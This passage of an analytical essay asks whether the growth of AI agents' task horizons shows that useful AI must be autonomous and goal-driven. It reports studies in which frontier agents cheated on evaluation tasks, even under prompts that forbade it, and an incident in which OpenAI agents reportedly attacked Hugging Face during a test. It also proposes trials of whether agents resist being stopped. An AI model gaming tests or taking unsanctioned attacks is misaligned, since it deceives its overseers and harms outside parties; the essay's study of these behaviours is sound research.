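| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The strongest agents in the table cheat least. If longer horizons brought more unwanted pursuit of goals, we would expect the reverse. METR has not published horizons for all 20 models that Gray Swan tested, so nobody can calculate the correlation properly, but horizon looks like a poor predictor of cheating. Fable 5.2 is more capable than Opus 5.5 and cheats at the same rate. The two Gemini 4 models in the table came out within a week of each other, and one cheats more than twice as often as the other. Faisal gives an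 interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is certainly real.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar lack of pattern in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 475 runs per model. Differences that small could be chance, so the three successive OpenAI models show no clear trend. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. It concluded that training techniques, and "not just raw capability", substantially affect cheating, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

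Instructions also make a large difference, which bears on Christiano's point that people can change what an agent pursues by changing the prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut this by about three quarters, to 8.5%. That is far more control than a fixed hidden goal would allow. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and because it explicitly forbade this, misunderstanding the rules can't easily explain what they did.

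Cheating fits Christiano's prediction fairly well, since an agent that has learned to seek whatever earns a reward will sometimes get the score without doing the work. Cheating doesn't show that the agent has an aim that outlasts the task, but it may still be harmful. Faisal reports Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test in July 2026 attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so highly capable agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted.

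Longer horizons can also make a low cheating rate matter more. Suppose an agent cheats on 0.8% of ordinary tasks and takes on a project of 100 such tasks. If each task carries the same independent risk, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At 4.1% per task, the chance is over 98%. So as projects grow, an agent could cheat in a larger share of them even if its inclination to cheat stayed the same or fell somewhat.

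## What horizon growth can and cannot show about the old claim

To get from METR's graph to the entanglement claim, someone has to argue roughly as follows:

1. AI agents can finish longer and longer tasks alone.
2. AI is becoming more useful at the same time.
3. So useful AI needs autonomy.
4. So useful AI will be an agent whose goals endanger people.

METR's measurements bear on step 1, which is well supported. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the estimated growth rate, and allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people widened the error bars on individual horizons by only 14%.

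Step 2 depends on revenue, surveys and company records. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that as agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The study also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Tracking the same people gives better evidence than comparing keen and reluctant users, though people may adopt a tool when they have work that suits it.

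Step 3 is about what would happen without the autonomy, so testing it requires data on the same model under closer direction. The closest data are Anthropic's comparison of chat with automated calls and OpenAI's figures on interventions, and both suggest that human help raises success on long tasks. Step 4 is about aims, so the relevant data include how often agents cheat and whether they drop a goal when someone changes it. Revenue is not evidence about aims, because a customer would pay at least as much for an agent with no aim beyond the job.

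### Four explanations of the joint growth

The move from step 2 to step 3 relies on one explanation of why horizons and usefulness have risen together, but there are at least four possible explanations.

The capability version of the claim, that useful work requires autonomy, may be true. If so, valuable problems involve so many connected decisions that nobody could direct the work from outside, and AI could become much more useful only by working alone for longer.

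General competence may raise both usefulness and autonomy. A model that reasons better gives better answers to single questions and also gets further into a long task before making a mistake it can't recover from. Nguyen and Fithian's single ability score for each model matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, as one would expect if the horizon mostly reflects general ability.

Companies may train for autonomy because buyers pay for it, as the market version holds. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that competition between AI companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems. If demand is the reason, different customers might have led the same companies to build something else.

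Value may instead come mostly from short steps, while task horizons grow for unrelated reasons. The customer-support tool and the early growth of ChatGPT are the best evidence for this.

| Explanation | The same model in short steps, if human time were free | If developers stopped training on long tasks | Where new value appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work requires autonomy | Fails at valuable tasks it could finish alone | Usefulness stalls | Long tasks |
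| General competence raises both | Does at least as well | Horizons and usefulness both keep growing | Tasks of every length |
| Buyers pay for autonomy | Does at least as well | Horizons stall, but answers to short requests keep improving | Long tasks |
| Value comes from short steps | Does at least as well | Value hardly changes | Short tasks |

Most new value should appear in long tasks whether buyers pay for autonomy or the work requires it, so even detailed sales figures can't separate these two explanations. To separate them, we would need to know whether the same model could have done the work under close direction. The general-competence explanation is the hardest to distinguish from the others by looking at present use, because it differs most clearly in what would happen if developers trained their models differently.

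The explanations can all be partly true. A bank that runs agents overnight may be paying for autonomy, while a teacher who asks for help with worksheets gets all the value from short steps. How much of the growth each explanation accounts for probably differs between kinds of work.

### The missing comparison

METR has no tasks in which a person and a model go back and forth, so its graph shows only how each model performs without a person's guidance, with no guided results for comparison. The graph would look the same if guidance had multiplied every model's horizon by four, or if it had helped enormously in 2024 and made no difference by 2026.

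*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) comes close to the comparison. It describes three teams of people who worked with AI on a research problem, and a fully automatic pipeline that worked on the same problem. The pipeline produced a complete draft without human intervention in the time left in the session. However, no independent reviewer scored the quality of any of the drafts, and the paper calls the automatic run "a mechanism probe, not a control condition". It also points out that the run left the work of checking to whoever read the draft later.

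*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports a trial with random assignment, which the research sprint lacked. The trial tested an agent that helps administrators manage the rules for who can log in to a company's systems. Administrators with the agent were 48% more accurate on average, and over 200% more accurate on a task of finding missing rules. But the comparison group had no agent, so the trial measured the value of the agent's help, not of letting it act alone. The administrators seem to have used the time saved on searching to check results and make decisions. The paper leaves how autonomy and oversight interact to future research.

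METR prefers tasks that a program can score, which makes its graph even harder to use as evidence here. Automatic checking helps developers train agents to work alone, and it also makes delegation worthwhile. It could therefore raise both the horizon and the value of delegation in programming, even if most other useful work needed no autonomy. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers the central question to be how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

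### Two rising curves

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will line up almost perfectly on a graph, whatever the cause. AI companies' revenue tracks the time horizon, but so does the number of people using AI, and probably the amount of electricity it uses.

The relationship between horizons and revenue has also changed over time. If horizons have grown tenfold a year since 2024, revenue grew by about 42% for each doubling of the horizon in 2024, 59% in 2025 and 87% in early 2026. Each doubling might have become more valuable, perhaps because a jump from four hours to eight matters more to a business than one from four minutes to eight. Or revenue might depend on factors mostly unrelated to the horizon, such as how many companies have finished AI trials and signed contracts.

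Departures from the trend would be more informative. If a longer horizon itself creates value, revenue should grow unusually fast after a model lands well above the trend and slow down after one falls short of it. Even that would not rule out general competence as the explanation, because a model with a surprisingly long horizon is usually better at answering short questions too. There are also only a handful of leading models a year, and the market changes between releases.

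### No scale for capability

The claim that usefulness grows in step with capability requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no such scale and that benchmark scores can only rank models.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 719. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 accounts for 59% of all the progress up to Opus 4.6 if we count in minutes, but about 9% if we count in doublings from GPT-2's two seconds. Both percentages come from the same measurements, which don't show which way of counting is closer to real progress.

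Lewis also suggests why horizons grow exponentially. The share of METR's tasks that the best models pass has risen roughly in a straight line, apart from a steeper stretch since 2024, and each extra six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Lewis thinks equal gains double the horizon because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A times table takes a moment to recall, while a graduate exam question might take an outsider weeks of study. If so, a model that improved by equal steps would have an exponentially growing horizon.

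If Lewis is right, the exponential growth of both horizons and revenue is poor evidence that one drives the other, since the shape of the horizon curve depends partly on the choice of unit. The objection doesn't affect step 1, because the tasks are still getting longer in human hours, and employers care about hours. It doesn't affect rankings either, so one can still ask whether models with longer horizons tend to be more useful. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because they count something people care about directly. But they too are weak evidence for step 3, since a customer's payment doesn't show whether the work needed autonomy.

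### Yudkowsky and Soares on hard problems

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superhuman AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. In the book's online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites METR's exponential trend and states that "the longer the task, the more initiative the AI will need".

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* asks whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without being persistent and strategic, and answers "Possibly", since a few simple drug discoveries might be enough. It says that curing cancer is more likely to need a system that pursues the problem doggedly, though it is hard to be sure, and it makes the same claim about ageing with much more confidence. More generally, it argues that tenacious individuals and institutions have solved big scientific and engineering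 problems, and that a mind with no tenacity is unlikely to match their record.

On this reading, useful chatbots are not a counterexample, because the claim is about problems far harder than a customer's billing question. That makes the claim more defensible but METR's graph less relevant to it. Most of the graph's tasks are software problems that a skilled person could finish in a few days. If drive becomes necessary only for something like curing ageing, growth over the present range of tasks could continue for years without showing how hard a problem must be to require it.

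*Aren't AIs just tools?* also says that AI companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. This market explanation is surely true. If companies train models to work alone because it sells, horizons would have grown whether or not hard problems demand initiative. The trend therefore can't count as independent support for the argument about hard problems.

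In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it. He questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The dispute is partly about words, since Yudkowsky and Soares define wanting by behaviour. The remaining question is whether an AI would keep steering towards an outcome after someone with the authority to stop it had asked it to stop, which measurements of task length don't test.

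### Organisations as the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than the models' abilities will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They treat this as a reason to work on faster and better trials, not as proof that AI will disappoint. Two of them set out the basic view earlier, in an April 2025 essay. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate species.

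If they are right, usefulness should lag behind the horizon and then jump when people reorganise their work. Some evidence supports this. In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. At Anthropic itself, human attention had become the bottleneck by August 2026. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents were logging six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week, and employees were building tools to keep track of their agents.

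This makes it risky to credit a rise in value to the latest model. A company might start saving money in June because of a model released in May, or because it changed its approval process after a year of argument. But this doesn't rule out the market version of the entanglement claim. When attention is scarce, one obvious way to reorganise is to read less of what the agents write, which gives the agents more autonomy in practice.

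Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their project CRUX, which tests agents on long, messy work, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. METR has found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the gap can still widen if they improve faster on verifiable ones. A widening gap would be good evidence against treating METR's trend as a trend in general usefulness, but weaker evidence about whether usefulness requires autonomy, because nobody tested the same models on the same papers with a scientist directing them.

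### A capable AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to build a system that would make the capability version false. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Neither part would try to cause any particular outcome.

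Such a system could still help with experiments. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, and the first gives a 90% chance of a positive result in an experiment while the second gives 10%. A positive result would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 90%. If both theories gave the same chance, the result wouldn't help decide between them. A system that only reports these probabilities would let a person pick the more informative experiment, and it wouldn't need any preference about the result.

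Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can do almost nothing. A developer can therefore reduce risk by limiting one of these without giving up the others. They suggest, for example, letting a system plan only over a short horizon. Comparing short steps with long runs would measure how much usefulness this limit would sacrifice.

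They also worry that predictions can influence the world, as when a forecast changes an election. They propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. They expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. They think current systems become more dangerous with scale.

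Bengio and colleagues admit the obvious weakness of their Scientist AI proposal, which is that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, doing what it says and reporting what happened. Karnofsky's tool AI has the same problem, and Bengio and colleagues answer it with technical guardrails, security and law. So even if Scientist AI succeeded completely, it would refute only the idea that useful thinking requires autonomy, and buyers might still prefer the agent. METR's trend is not evidence against the proposal, because METR measures systems that act, and a Scientist AI that only answered questions would have no such horizon.

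### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would use the same model throughout and vary its autonomy. For each of a few hundred real tasks, a company could randomly decide whether the agent needs approval for every step, stops for review after each stretch of work that would take a person half an hour, or runs until it finishes. Outsiders would score the results without knowing how much autonomy the agent had, and the company would record how much time people spent on each task.

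About 130 tasks per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 67% success, the gap that Anthropic's data suggest between automated calls and chat on tasks of three and a half hours. To find out whether that gap changes between an older model and a newer one, the company would need around 250 tasks in each of four groups, or a thousand in total. Somewhat more would be safer, since tasks done by the same person aren't independent. METR's second trial with developers included over 800 tasks, so a trial of this size is feasible. Fewer developers should refuse to take part, because everybody would have AI, although they might still hold back jobs that would be tedious to approve step by step.

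The company would have to report success and human time separately, because readers who saw only the minutes saved could easily mistake the market explanation for the capability one. In the earlier example of an eight-hour job, a longer horizon saved much more human time when a person delegated the job with a quick check than when they split it up, even though by assumption nothing in the job required autonomy. The capability explanation would hold only if the closely directed agent failed at valuable tasks that the free one finished, even when people had all the time they wanted.

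A trial also needs to measure quality separately. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) simulated AI workflows that could automate the same share of tasks but made errors at different rates. The workflow with more errors needed considerably more expert evaluation before an organisation could reach its target level of automation. Two groups in a trial could therefore look equally autonomous but need very different amounts of expert evaluation.

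METR could run a related test on its existing tasks by measuring a guided horizon alongside the usual one. A person could comment on the agent's work for up to, say, five minutes per hour of task length, but could not do any of the work. Without the time limit, a skilled guide could more or less dictate the solution. Suppose a model has a horizon of 3 hours alone and 12 with guidance, and a year later its successor manages 30 hours alone. If the guided horizon has risen to 120 hours, guidance still multiplies the horizon by four, which points to general competence. If it has risen only to 36, agents have mostly learned to do without help that people used to give, which would fit companies training for autonomy. A guided horizon below 30 would mean that human involvement was making the results worse. That would be the best evidence yet for the capability explanation, provided the guides were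 good at their job.

Accidents can provide a rougher version of these tests, as when OpenAI suddenly tightened the restrictions on its agents in July 2026. If the company recorded how much its teams achieved in the weeks before and after, it could estimate how much the agents' lost freedom had contributed. The comparison would be messy, because a service that researchers relied on was also shut down for a time.

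AI companies could show where value comes from across the economy by publishing a table of tasks, grouped by how long they would take a human and how many interventions they needed. For each group, the table would give the number of tasks and the hours saved after subtracting time spent on checking and repairs. Anthropic already estimates much of this for samples of its traffic. The human time each intervention takes is harder to measure, and Kwa suggests collecting it from detailed logs or screen recordings. The market explanation would be hard to defend if most of the hours saved came from short tasks, and the short-step explanation would be hard to defend if most came from long tasks with no interventions.

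None of this would test step 4. To test it, researchers could give agents long tasks, change the goal or ask them to stop partway through, and see whether models with longer horizons resist more. Menon and colleagues did something similar with simulated stock portfolios, but over short runs. The models compared should have had the same safety training, which is difficult for outside researchers to arrange. The developers with the most capable agents may also work hardest to stop them cheating, which could hide a real link between long horizons and unwanted goals.

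Advocates on both sides could also commit to predictions in advance. When Soares published *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a commenter asked him for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and offered one himself. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer to a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. A novel is a long piece of work that no program can grade, so the prediction tests a kind of task that METR's graph mostly leaves out.
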